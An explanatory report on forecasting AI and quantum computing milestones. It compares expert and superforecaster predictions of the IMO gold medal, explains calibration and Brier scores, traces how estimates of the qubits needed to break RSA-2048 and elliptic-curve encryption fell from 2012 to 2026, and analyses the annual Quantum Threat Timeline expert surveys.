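# Do quantum computing and AI arrive earlier than forecast? The cases, the explanations and the lessons for forecasters

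## What does it mean for a technology to arrive earlier than forecast?

Technology forecasters estimate when a machine will first be able to do a particular task, or how well machines will do it by a given year. Many published estimates for artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing have moved earlier in recent years, and some AI milestones came well before experts expected.

The best-known case in AI is the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best pre-university mathematicians. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were experts on those threats and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. They estimated when an AI system would win gold at the olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters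 gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025 and the experts 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's coordinators gave its answers 35 points out of 42, but did not examine how the system had produced them.

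The quantum case concerns RSA-2048, a common form of the encryption that protects bank traffic and private messages. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million qubits, its basic hardware units, could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. Gidney (2025) estimated that one with fewer than a million qubits could do it in under a week.

### An event, a change of mind and a smaller requirement

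Of the two cases, only the olympiad result is an early arrival, because people stated a forecast and the event has since happened, so we can compare the two. An event arrives early if it happens before the median date, the year by which a forecaster thinks it is as likely as not to have happened. Superforecasters put only a 2.3% chance on the medal coming in 2025 or sooner, so their median date must have been later than 2025, and the medal came before it.

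In the RSA case, Gidney kept the hardware assumptions of 2019, including an error in one operation per thousand, and found a way to do the task with fewer qubits. No one built a larger machine or broke the encryption. He published a resource estimate, a calculation of the qubits and running time that a task would need on assumed hardware. It contains no date, and deriving one requires a forecast of how fast the hardware will grow. The size of the reduction also depends on the measure. The number of qubits dropped at least twentyfold, but the running time rose from eight hours to as much as a week. Qubits multiplied by hours therefore come to about 160 million in the older estimate and, at the stated limits, 168 million in the newer one. The qubit count still matters more for most purposes, because it determines how large a machine somebody has to build.

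A forecast can also change before the technology arrives. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, put the first "truly general AI" at 2049 in 2021, at 2037 in 2022 and at 2033 in 2023. These figures come from *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed*, a page of supplementary material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The predicted date moved sixteen years earlier in two years because the forecasters changed their minds, perhaps for excellent reasons, and not because anyone had built a general AI. If such a system appears in 2049, the 2021 forecast will have been correct and the later revisions an overreaction.

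One of these can lead to another. A smaller requirement may persuade experts to bring a date forward, and the event may then come by that date or sooner. But either step may not happen, and counting all of these as early arrivals gives a total far higher than the true number.

### How to read a probability and how to score one

A probability forecast gives the chance of an outcome, so a forecaster who puts an event at 2.3% still allows that it could happen. To forecast when an event will happen, the forecaster spreads the probability over the years, and the running total climbs from zero toward 100%. The median date is when the total passes 50%, and a 90% interval runs from the date it passes 5% to the date it passes 95%.

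The 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* had a median date of 21 November 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind chatbots.) They put a quarter of the probability before 21 June 2025 and another quarter after 25 August 2026, including 7.1% after the start of 2030. The middle half of the distribution therefore covers 14 months, but a 90% interval with 5% in each tail extends past the start of 2030. Forecasts of dates are often lopsided like this because an event can slip by decades but cannot happen before today. The requirement that the model be publicly available also matters. Google DeepMind's July result did not by itself settle the question, because the company planned to give a version of the system to trusted testers before releasing it to subscribers.

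Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30% of the events given a 30% probability occur. If date forecasts are well calibrated, about half of all events come before their median dates, and about one in ten falls outside its 90% interval. Calibration can be judged only from a long record of forecasts. The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave an example of poor calibration. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained about half the time when the stated chance of rain was 80% or higher.

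Brier also proposed the score that now carries his name. In its usual modern form, half the size of his original, one takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the result. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Here is the olympiad question, treated as a plain yes or no on gold by 2025:

| Forecast | Probability of gold | Score, since it happened | Score if it had not |
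|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The coin toss gets the better score here, which shows how little we can learn from one question. Averages over many questions are more informative. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but writes down p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggeration and timidity therefore both worsen the score on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when the forecaster's single best choice is to report the probability they believe, as it is here.

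Good calibration alone does not make forecasts very useful. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21 on the modern Brier scale, where lower is better. The actual forecaster scored about 0.095 because he distinguished wet periods from dry ones fairly well.

### One surprise and a run of them

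If a calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 43 events, about one of them should happen. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers, so one unlikely event happening would not be surprising. The experts gave the medal 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so it favours the experts by a factor of a little under four. This is modest evidence, and a few questions on which the superforecasters did better could cancel it.

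People also choose which surprises to retell. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed* cites a 1903 New York Times article that put a working flying machine one to ten million years off, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. Few people reprint articles that confidently predicted machines that never came.

A run of misses in the same direction is harder to dismiss than a single miss. If a forecaster's median dates are sound, each event is as likely to come before its date as after it. The chance that five out of five events arrive early is then one in 32, and the chance that ten out of ten do is less than one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that the events are independent, but AI milestones mostly are not. A single unforeseen advance in language models can bring five of them forward together, and those five errors may then amount to little more than one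 surprise.

Scoring only the events that have already happened can also make sound forecasts look too late. Suppose a hundred events each have a sound median date of 2040, and perhaps ten have happened by 2026. All ten are early, so someone who scores only those ten will find that the forecasters erred toward lateness every time. Scoring every event whose median date has passed, including those that have not happened, avoids this bias.

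### Qubits, error correction and Shor's algorithm

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can hold a blend of the two, called a superposition, and a group of qubits can hold a joint blend of every possible string of 0s and 1s. Measurement returns only one string, so the steps of a quantum algorithm must make useless answers cancel each other and leave useful ones.

In 1994 Peter Shor found a way to factor large numbers with a quantum computer. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. Shor's algorithm relies on a pattern in remainders. For example, if N is 15 and the starting number is 7, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 gives remainders that repeat every four steps: 7, 4, 13, 1.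 Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. (Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another.) For a 617-digit N, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can process all the exponents in superposition and use interference to find the cycle's length.

Elliptic-curve encryption, which secures Bitcoin among other things, depends on a different problem, finding a secret number that connects two points on a curve. A version of Shor's method solves that as well. Ordinary computers might need billions of years to solve either problem, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. The literature uses "cryptographically relevant quantum computer" for what this report calls a code-breaking quantum computer,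 a machine able to break widely used public-key encryption.

The main obstacle is noise, because the 2019 design needs about three billion of one type of logical operation, and hardware that fails once in a thousand operations would ruin the calculation almost at once. Engineers therefore use error correction. In the most familiar scheme, the surface code, they spread one unit of quantum information redundantly over a grid of physical qubits, so that the machine can find and repair an error in any one of them. The whole grid then serves as a single reliable logical qubit. Each logical qubit takes a few hundred to a few thousand physical ones, according to Physics World. By Gidney and Ekerå's formula, their design needs roughly 6,200 logical qubits for RSA-2048, and the 20 million physical qubits provide these and the machinery around them. Google's leading processor, Willow, has 105 physical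 qubits. Headlines about qubits may mean either kind, so readers need to know which one is being counted.

### Benchmarks, training compute and time horizons

Nobody can count the ability of an AI system as one counts qubits, so forecasters work with stand-ins. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 software problems taken from real projects. Benchmarks make good forecasting questions because the answer is a number, and they wear out quickly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. (Theirs is a report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and by their own account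 language models wrote most of the first draft under human direction and checking.)

Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a system, or adjusting it to its data before anyone uses it. It is an input, like the number of qubits in a quantum computer. Forecasters like it because it follows from chip prices and budgets, which are easier to project than ability. Their forecasts become risky when they infer a particular skill from more compute.

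A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. If the 50% horizon is one hour, the system succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes. A higher success rate gives a shorter horizon for the same system, so two horizons are comparable only at the same rate.

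### The claim and what would count against it

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed* states the popular claim in a heading, "Experts keep being surprised by how fast AI progress happens." It supports this with the Metaculus dates, which are revisions to forecasts, and the olympiad medal, which is an event. A testable version of the claim that includes quantum computing is that events in these two fields come before experts' median dates clearly more than half the time, and more often than a single shared cause would explain.

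Evidence against the claim that technologies arrive earlier than forecast would be a fair number of events that came late, median dates that passed without the event, or forecasts that were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides some, comparing 421 people's forecasts with results at the end of 2025. They forecast scores for a fixed date, so a result above the forecast is equivalent to an early arrival. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best system reached 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Forecasts were much too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against an actual 82%), and for the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion). The record is mixed, and this group was inclined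 to expect fast progress, since half of them thought machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their close forecasts therefore don't show that experts in general avoid forecasting too late.

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who expected the medal to come later than it did were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected that by 2024 green hydrogen would be cheaper, and machines would be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air, than turned out to be the case. These errors are evidence against a general rule that forecasters underrate technology, so the claim that AI and quantum computing arrive earlier than forecast needs support specific to those two fields.

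For the most ambitious targets, hardly any forecasts can be scored yet. Sarma and colleagues note that the field of forecasting human-level AI lacks resolved forecasts (those whose answers are now known) against which to check anyone's calibration. Nobody has shown a code-breaking quantum computer either, so everything offered as proof that it is "ahead of schedule" is either a revised date or a smaller resource estimate. That claim could fail simply because the experts' median dates pass with RSA-2048 still unbroken.

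## Why has the estimated size of a code-breaking quantum computer fallen so far?

The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen about 44,000-fold in 14 years. In 2012, Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated about a billion, according to Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 survey of earlier work. Google's estimates were 20 million in 2019 and under a million in 2025. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) lowered the figure to under 100,000 in February, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 22,593 in October. Qubit-hours in the table are physical qubits multiplied by the expected running time.

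| Year | Authors | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-hours | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Fowler and colleagues | about 1 billion | 1.1 days | 26 billion | Flat grid, links between neighbours only, 0.1% error rate, one round of error checks per microsecond |
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 142 million | As in 2012 |
| 2025 | Gidney | under 1 million | under a week | 107 million | As in 2019 |
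| February 2026 | Webster and colleagues | under 100,000 | about a month | about 70 million | Same error rate and speed, but with links to distant qubits |
| October 2026 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 1.7 million | "Cat" qubits with a 0.05% rate of one kind of error and almost none of the other |

The estimates from 2012 to 2025 are for nearly the same hypothetical computer. Fowler's team assumed faster control electronics, which if anything lowered the older estimate. Over that period the qubit count fell about 1,100-fold through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result with fewer resources on the same hardware. The remaining 40-fold reduction came in 2026, when researchers began to assume different hardware.

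Google rounded up both of its headline running times. In the 2019 design, one run takes 5.1 hours and has a 31% chance of failing, so the expected time is 7.4 hours. In the 2025 design, a run takes about 12 hours, the method needs 9.2 runs on average, and an uncorrected error spoils about 7% of them, so the expected time is 4.96 days. Gidney also rounded up his qubit count, from 897,864 to a million, because he was "a bit worried" about the densest part of the machine's storage.

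### Fewer operations and fewer factories

Most of the resources Shor's algorithm needs go to one operation, the Toffoli gate, which flips a bit if two other bits are both 1. Engineers can build addition and multiplication out of it. The surface code cannot perform it directly, so each Toffoli gate uses up a specially prepared quantum state called a magic state. Part of the machine must therefore serve as factories that turn many error-prone magic states into a few more reliable ones.

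Fowler's design had 1,200 of these factories and the 2019 design had 28. The factories were of different kinds, so the comparison is rough, but the number fell mainly because the 2019 design needs far fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney and Ekerå count 2.7 billion for the 2019 design and 340 billion for Fowler's.

Much of the reduction came from precomputed tables. Shor's algorithm raises a number to an enormous power through a long series of multiplications, one for each bit of the exponent. Gidney and Ekerå processed several bits together by looking up products that an ordinary computer had calculated in advance. They also used a variant of the algorithm by Ekerå and Johan Håstad that finds the sum of the two secret primes instead of the length of the cycle, which makes the exponent a quarter shorter. The sum is enough to break the key because the product of the primes, N, is public. If N is 15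 and the sum is 8, the primes must be 3 and 5.

Even so, most of the 2019 machine is overhead. A simplified version of its layout has 226 by 63 patches, 14,238 in all, each with 1,568 physical qubits. A quarter of the patches make magic states, the numbers in the calculation need only about 6,200 logical qubits, and corridors take up much of the rest.

### Arithmetic with small remainders

The 2025 saving begins with how the machine stores numbers. When N has 2,048 bits, the remainders in Shor's algorithm can also be 2,048 bits long. The earlier designs that used the fewest logical qubits needed 1.5 for each bit of N. According to Gidney, people widely assumed that one qubit per bit was the minimum, since arithmetic on a 2,048-bit number seemed to need a register of 2,048 qubits. May and Schlieper had shown in 2019 that the algorithm works with a single bit of the arithmetic result, but nobody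 knew how to compute that bit without also computing all the others.

Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to do it in 2024, in *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Factoring*. They replace a large number with the remainders it leaves when divided by many small primes. With the primes 3, 5 and 7, for example, 17 leaves remainders of 2, 2 and 3, and 4 leaves 1, 4 and 4. Multiplying the two remainders for each prime gives 2, 8 and 12, and dividing each product by its prime leaves 2, 3 and 5. Those are the remainders of 68, which is 17 × 4, and no step involved a number larger than 12. Every whole number below 105 (3 × 5 × 7) has its own pattern of remainders, so the pattern identifies it.

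For RSA-2048 the primes are larger and there are thousands of them. Gidney gives an example with about 25,000 primes of 22 bits each. For each prime in turn, the quantum computer calculates the remainder of the huge product, which fits into about 20 qubits, adds that remainder's contribution to a running total, and erases the remainder. The total can be short as well, because the machine keeps only its leading bits, 33 of them in Gidney's design. Since the steps are additions, the rounding errors only add up, whereas in a long multiplication every later step would magnify them. The algorithm can still find the cycle when the answer is slightly inaccurate.

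Chevignard and colleagues estimated, in a preliminary count, that this needs 1,633 logical qubits instead of 6,144. But it takes some 69 billion Toffoli gates per run and about 60 runs, roughly a thousand times the total of the 2019 design. They did not convert this into physical qubits. As it stood, the method was a poor trade-off because, by Gidney's reckoning, it used six times fewer logical qubits but required a thousand times more work.

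Gidney then cut the Toffoli count by more than a hundredfold, to 6.5 billion for a complete factoring. He read the exponent six bits at a time from tables and replaced many multiplications with additions of logarithms. He also got the remainder for each new prime by adding the difference to the previous remainder, instead of erasing it and starting again as the earlier method did.

### Denser storage and cheaper magic states

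Another drawback of working with remainders is that the machine has to hold the whole exponent for the entire run, because the calculation for each small prime uses all of it again. Older designs could measure the exponent a few bits at a time and reuse the qubits. In Gidney's design the exponent takes up 1,280 of about 1,400 logical qubits, and nearly all of them are idle at any moment.

Idle logical qubits can be packed more tightly. An ordinary surface-code patch uses 1,352 physical qubits to encode one logical qubit. Gidney groups patches together and adds a second layer of checks across each group, called yoking. These checks catch the rare patch that fails, so each patch can be smaller, and an idle logical qubit needs only 430 physical qubits. Without yoking, the same machine would need about 2.1 million physical qubits.

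Making magic states also came to require fewer qubits. The 2019 design has 28 factories, each covering 15 by 8 patches, that distill large numbers of low-quality states into fewer, better ones. In 2024 Gidney, Noah Shutty and Cody Jones published a method called cultivation, which starts with one small state, checks it repeatedly while enlarging it, and discards the attempts that fail. The 2025 design uses cultivation as the first stage and has only six factories, each covering 3 by 4 patches.

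The 2025 machine's physical qubits are divided into 550,400 for the dense storage, 177,112 for the logical qubits in active use, and 170,352 for the factories and workspace.

### How much of the 2025 saving was paid for in time

The 2025 design is much slower than the 2019 one because its six factories together produce one magic state every 25 microseconds and it needs more than twice as many Toffoli gates. The number of qubits fell 22-fold but the running time grew 16-fold, so Gidney achieved most of the saving in qubits by running the computation for longer. Total qubit-hours fell by only a quarter, from 142 million to 107 million. The rounded figures, 160 million and 120 million, give the same reduction if the newer design's million qubits are counted for the roughly five days they are needed, rather than the full week in the headline.

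This accounting understates the result, however, because Gidney found a design in which running longer greatly reduces the number of qubits needed. Gidney and Ekerå had also worked out a slower version of their 2019 machine, with a single factory, but it still needed 16 million qubits for six days. Running longer saved few qubits in that design because the numbers and the space around them took up most of the chip. The 2025 machine needs about one-eighteenth as many qubits as that slower version and finishes a day sooner.

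Someone who wants to break thousands of keys cares about qubit-hours, the number of qubits multiplied by the running time, and the qubit-hours needed changed little in 2025. The larger cut came with the 2019 design, which needed over a hundred times fewer qubit-hours than earlier designs for comparable hardware. Size probably matters more than speed for when the first code-breaking machine could exist, and a week-long run is short enough for an attacker with a valuable target.

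### Other problems on the same kind of machine

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) separates savings from better methods from those that depend on assuming better hardware. Its chart of RSA-2048 estimates leaves out papers that reached lower numbers by assuming more connections between qubits or fewer errors, and the estimates still fall steeply. Most of the team, which includes Gidney, works at Google.

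The second series beside it tracks a problem unrelated to codes, calculating the lowest energy of FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms in the enzyme some bacteria use to take nitrogen from the air. The series counts the Toffoli gates in the best published method of each year, for a smaller and a larger model of the molecule, and it also falls sharply over about a decade. A Toffoli count depends much less on the hardware than a physical qubit count does, so the FeMoco series is clearer evidence of algorithmic progress. It also shows that the decline is not limited to factoring. But RSA and FeMoco are among the problems researchers have worked on hardest, so they are weak evidence of how fast requirements fall for a problem that few people study.

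Elliptic-curve encryption has had less attention, and Babbush and colleagues suggest that estimates for breaking it may therefore have further to fall. In March 2026 they estimated that breaking the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin would take either at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They published a cryptographic proof that they have the circuits but withheld the circuits. Both versions need about as many logical qubits as Gidney's RSA design but roughly 70 to 90 times fewer Toffoli gates, because the keys are much shorter. Fewer gates mean fewer chances of error, which allows smaller patches, and the whole machine would need under 500,000 physical qubits on the hardware assumed in 2025.

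The control electronics need about 10 microseconds to react to a measurement, and the team adds 5 for overhead, which makes 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate. At that rate, 70 million gates take 18 minutes and 90 million take 23. About half of the work depends only on the curve, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish in 9 or 12 minutes once a particular key appears. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a block of transactions, so a 9-minute attack is more likely than an 18-minute one to finish before a transaction is recorded.

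Babbush and colleagues describe the new total as nearly a 20-fold reduction in physical qubits. That ratio mixes two kinds of hardware, because the earlier estimate of about nine million was for a photonic machine. Their comparison of logical qubits and gates avoids this problem and gives a roughly tenfold improvement.

### Longer links and lopsided errors

In 2025 Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 by another factor of ten without changing his physical assumptions. Within a year, Webster and colleagues achieved a cut of that size by changing one of those assumptions.

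Hardware assumptions can change these estimates a lot without any new idea. Gidney and Ekerå's rule of thumb is that cutting the error rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, makes the qubit-hours about eight times smaller. The Pinnacle design needs under 100,000 qubits if a round of error checks takes a microsecond, but the same job takes a month with 9.5 million qubits if a round takes a millisecond, which is closer to the speed of trapped atoms.

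Webster and colleagues changed how the qubits are connected. On a flat grid where each qubit is linked only to its neighbours, the natural choice is the surface code, in which each patch holds a single logical qubit. If some links can reach further, the design can use a high-rate code, which holds many logical qubits in one block. The code in the Pinnacle design packs 16 logical qubits into a block of 1,020 physical ones, or about 64 physical qubits per logical qubit. Including the extra equipment for computing on them, the figure is about 100, against 1,352 for an active logical qubit in Gidney's design. The algorithm is a generalised version of Gidney's, so the new saving comes mostly from the code. The saving also carries over to other problems, such as a standard model of interacting electrons on a 16-by-16 lattice, where the count falls from 940,000 physical qubits to 58,000.

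Time paid for much of this step as well. The qubit count fell about ninefold from Gidney's and the running time rose about sixfold.

The October estimate is different because both numbers fell. It comes mostly from researchers at Alice & Bob, a French company that develops cat qubits. A cat qubit stores its state in an electromagnetic field that is in a superposition of two opposite phases. Qubits suffer two basic kinds of error. A bit flip swaps 0 and 1, and a phase flip disturbs the relation between the two halves of a superposition. Putting more photons into a cat qubit makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips become rare enough to ignore, error correction only has to handle phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits.

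Pappalardo and colleagues use 1,433 logical qubits, about as many as Gidney, so the arithmetic hardly accounts for the difference in machine size. Their machine needs about 16 physical qubits per logical qubit, including all overheads, while Gidney's needs about 640. They also describe a faster version, which would break RSA-2048 in an hour and a quarter with 610,530 cat qubits.

### Atoms, which are few and slow

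The smallest qubit counts are for machines made of single atoms held in place by laser beams. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes mostly from researchers at Oratomic, a start-up in California. The lasers can move atoms during a calculation, so any atom can interact with any other, which allows even denser codes than Pinnacle's. One of these codes stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, plus some helper atoms for the checks. However, a round of checks takes about a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on a superconducting chip.

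Oratomic's title therefore gives only half of the result. These are the 2026 estimates for a 256-bit elliptic curve:

| Authors | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting grid | under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues | Atoms | about 10,000 | almost 3 years |
| Cain and colleagues | Atoms | 11,961 | 264 days |
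| Cain and colleagues | Atoms, with many operations in parallel | about 26,000 | 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits (a rough upper bound) | 29,588 | about 1 hour |

The three-year figure comes from Andersen and Greplova (2026), *Expert commentary*, published by the Dutch quantum research institute QuTech after newspapers had picked up the number 10,000. They add that a machine of that size would need 100 years for RSA-2048. The Oratomic abstract gives the runtime with 26,000 atoms as "just a few days", but the body of the paper gives 10 days. For RSA-2048, the fastest design in the paper takes 97 days with about 102,000 atoms.

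Those faster designs also rest on weaker evidence than the slow ones. The 10-day figure assumes that the machine performs 130 Toffoli gates at once, and the 97-day figure assumes 1,160. Researchers have simulated the errors of only about ten such parallel operations at once, and Cain and colleagues call these estimates preliminary.

Xue and Covey (2026) describe a less extreme atomic machine in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*. They use the same code as Pinnacle, but only to store the idle exponent, which takes about 100,000 atoms. They do the arithmetic in ordinary surface-code patches because these are much easier to operate on. The machine needs half a million atoms spread over several linked modules. They warn that their estimate is not an accurate prediction of what RSA-2048 will require, since there are "simply too many choices for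 assumptions".

### What nobody has shown in hardware

No group has built any of these machines, and the gap between assumption and experiment varies a good deal.

The flat grid assumed in the 2019 and 2025 estimates is the most conservative. Babbush and colleagues describe its error rate and wiring as those of a scaled-up version of processors Google has already demonstrated. The scaling itself has not been demonstrated, and the RSA-2048 design needs more than 8,000 times as many qubits as Google's Willow has, all with errors of about one in a thousand, in 12-hour runs. Gidney also left for later a detailed simulation of his dense storage under a working load.

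The Pinnacle design needs qubits with links to as many as ten others, some of them distant, and the links cannot all lie in one plane. Babbush and colleagues note that nobody has shown even seven such links per qubit in a superconducting device. They prefer half a million qubits on a simple grid to under 100,000 on a complicated chip, because the complicated chip may be harder to make with low enough errors. Google builds simple grids, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the objection is specific, and Webster and colleagues concede part of it. While the calculation runs, an ordinary computer called a decoder has to read the results of the error checks and work out what went wrong. Webster and colleagues tested their codes with a slow, near-ideal decoder and left developing a fast one to future work. They also simulated logical operations only on the smaller codes in the family and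 extrapolated to the one that RSA-2048 requires.

Decoding is a problem for high-rate codes in general. Xue and Covey put the decoding time at 30 to 100 milliseconds, while designs for even the slow atomic machines include a check every millisecond. They also write that nobody had yet demonstrated the most basic operations on such codes.

The parts of an atom-based quantum computer are further along than the complete machine. Experimenters have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, trapped 6,100 atoms without computing on them and, in another experiment, made 360,000 laser traps with no atoms in them. The most advanced error-corrected system took several milliseconds per round of error checks, though its builders did not try to make it fast. Cain and colleagues assume one millisecond on a much larger machine. According to Andersen and Greplova, the challenge for chips is reaching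 the required number of qubits, while for atoms it is speed, stability and control.

The cat-qubit estimate depends most on the assumption that a given qubit has a bit flip only about once in 100 years. If bit flips happen once an hour instead, the machine needs another layer of protection, which doubles the qubit count to about 45,000. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge how far away this is and propose a smaller test, which is to break a 512-bit code of an older type that ordinary computers can already break. This would use every part of the algorithm and take 6,656 cat qubits 21 minutes. Even that would need a bit-flip time of about two months, far longer than anyone has measured.

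## Have experts' dates for a code-breaking quantum computer moved earlier?

A resource estimate contains no date, so a date for Q-Day, the day on which a code-breaking quantum computer first exists, has to come from people who know the hardware. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed them every year since 2019 for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies risk in finance. Their main figure is the experts' average estimate of the chance that such a machine will exist within ten years. On the more optimistic of their two ways of averaging, it was 27% in 2022, 31% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 49% in the 2025 edition. According to *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the experts believe the timeline has accelerated.

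Experts' dates for a code-breaking quantum computer are earlier than they were in 2024, but not earlier than in 2021. The rise in their estimates between 2022 and 2024 is about what would be expected from the passage of time alone.

### How the survey works

Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, asked 32 experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours. The experts answered for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, choosing one of seven ranges each time. Mosca and Piani have kept this question and its ranges the same since 2019. These were the 2024 answers for ten years:

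| Answer | Range | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 0–1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely | 1–5% | 11 |
| Unlikely | 5–30% | 7 |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 30–70% | 5 |
| Likely | 70–95% | 3 |
| Very likely | 95–99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely | 99–100% | 0 |

Averaging the bottom of each expert's range gives a pessimistic estimate of 19%, and averaging the top gives an optimistic one of 34%, where "optimistic" means expecting the machine sooner. Neither figure describes a typical expert, since fifteen of the 32 gave less than 5% and five gave more than 70%. One wrote that the odds of breaking RSA within ten years were "near-zero", but added that progress could speed up very suddenly.

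The 2025 edition had 26 respondents and gives 28% on the pessimistic reading, up nine points from 19% in the Institute's 2024 figures. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, exaggerates the change by writing that the pessimistic figure doubled from 14%. The Institute's 14% is the optimistic figure for five years.

### A window that ends a year later every year

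A question about the next ten years covered the period to 2032 when asked in 2022, and to 2035 when asked in 2025. Experts who never change their minds about when the machine will arrive will still give a higher probability every year, because the ten-year period ends a year later each time.

On the optimistic reading, the 2024 answers put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 34% by 2034 and 62% by 2039. If those 32 people had held the same views a year later, their ten-year answer, now for 2035, would have been about 40%, assuming a straight line between the two points. The 2025 figure was 49%, so about six points of the fifteen-point rise came from the later end date and nine from new opinions or new respondents.

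The earlier rises were only four points in 2023 and three in 2024. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives optimistic averages of 11% within five years and 31% within ten, or four points for each extra year. At that rate, the passage of time alone accounts for both rises.

It is better to compare forecasts for the same year. The *2021 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* (Mosca and Piani, 2022) surveyed 46 experts. On the pessimistic reading of their answers, they gave a 38% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within 15 years (by 2036) and a 63% chance within 20 (by 2041). The last column below interpolates linearly between those two figures.

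| Edition | Respondents | Chance within 15 years (pessimistic) | Window ends | What the 2021 experts gave for that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46 | 38% | 2036 | 38% |
| 2023 | 37 | 33% | 2038 | about 48% |
| 2024 | 32 | 39% | 2039 | about 53% |
| 2025 | 26 | 51% | 2040 | about 58% |

Every group surveyed after 2021 gave lower odds for a given year than the 2021 group did, although the gap has narrowed. The year when the average odds pass 50%, a rough stand-in for a median date, moved from about 2038 in the 2021 survey to between 2041 and 2042 in the 2024 survey, then back to about 2040 in the 2025 survey.

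Mosca and Piani noticed this too. According to Ivezic, they write that the 2019 to 2021 surveys gave higher odds for the mid-2030s than the ones that followed, and they warn against reading this as a slowdown in the technology. They attribute the dip of 2022 and 2023 to a reassessment after the pandemic, when venture capital tightened and some research programmes paused. That may well be right, but if funding and mood can push the dates back by years, they may also explain some of the recent rise.

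### Small numbers and a narrow question

The people who answer also change from year to year. In 2021 Mosca and Piani looked separately at the 21 experts who had answered all three surveys up to then. This group's ten-year odds fell with each survey, even though each ten-year window ended a year later than the last. Their odds for 15 years and beyond rose. In the 2024 report, Mosca and Piani suggest that this can happen as researchers come to understand the obstacles, growing more confident that the machine will eventually be built but less inclined to expect it soon. By 2024, 14 people had answered every survey, and their estimates for a given calendar year had changed less than those of the full group.

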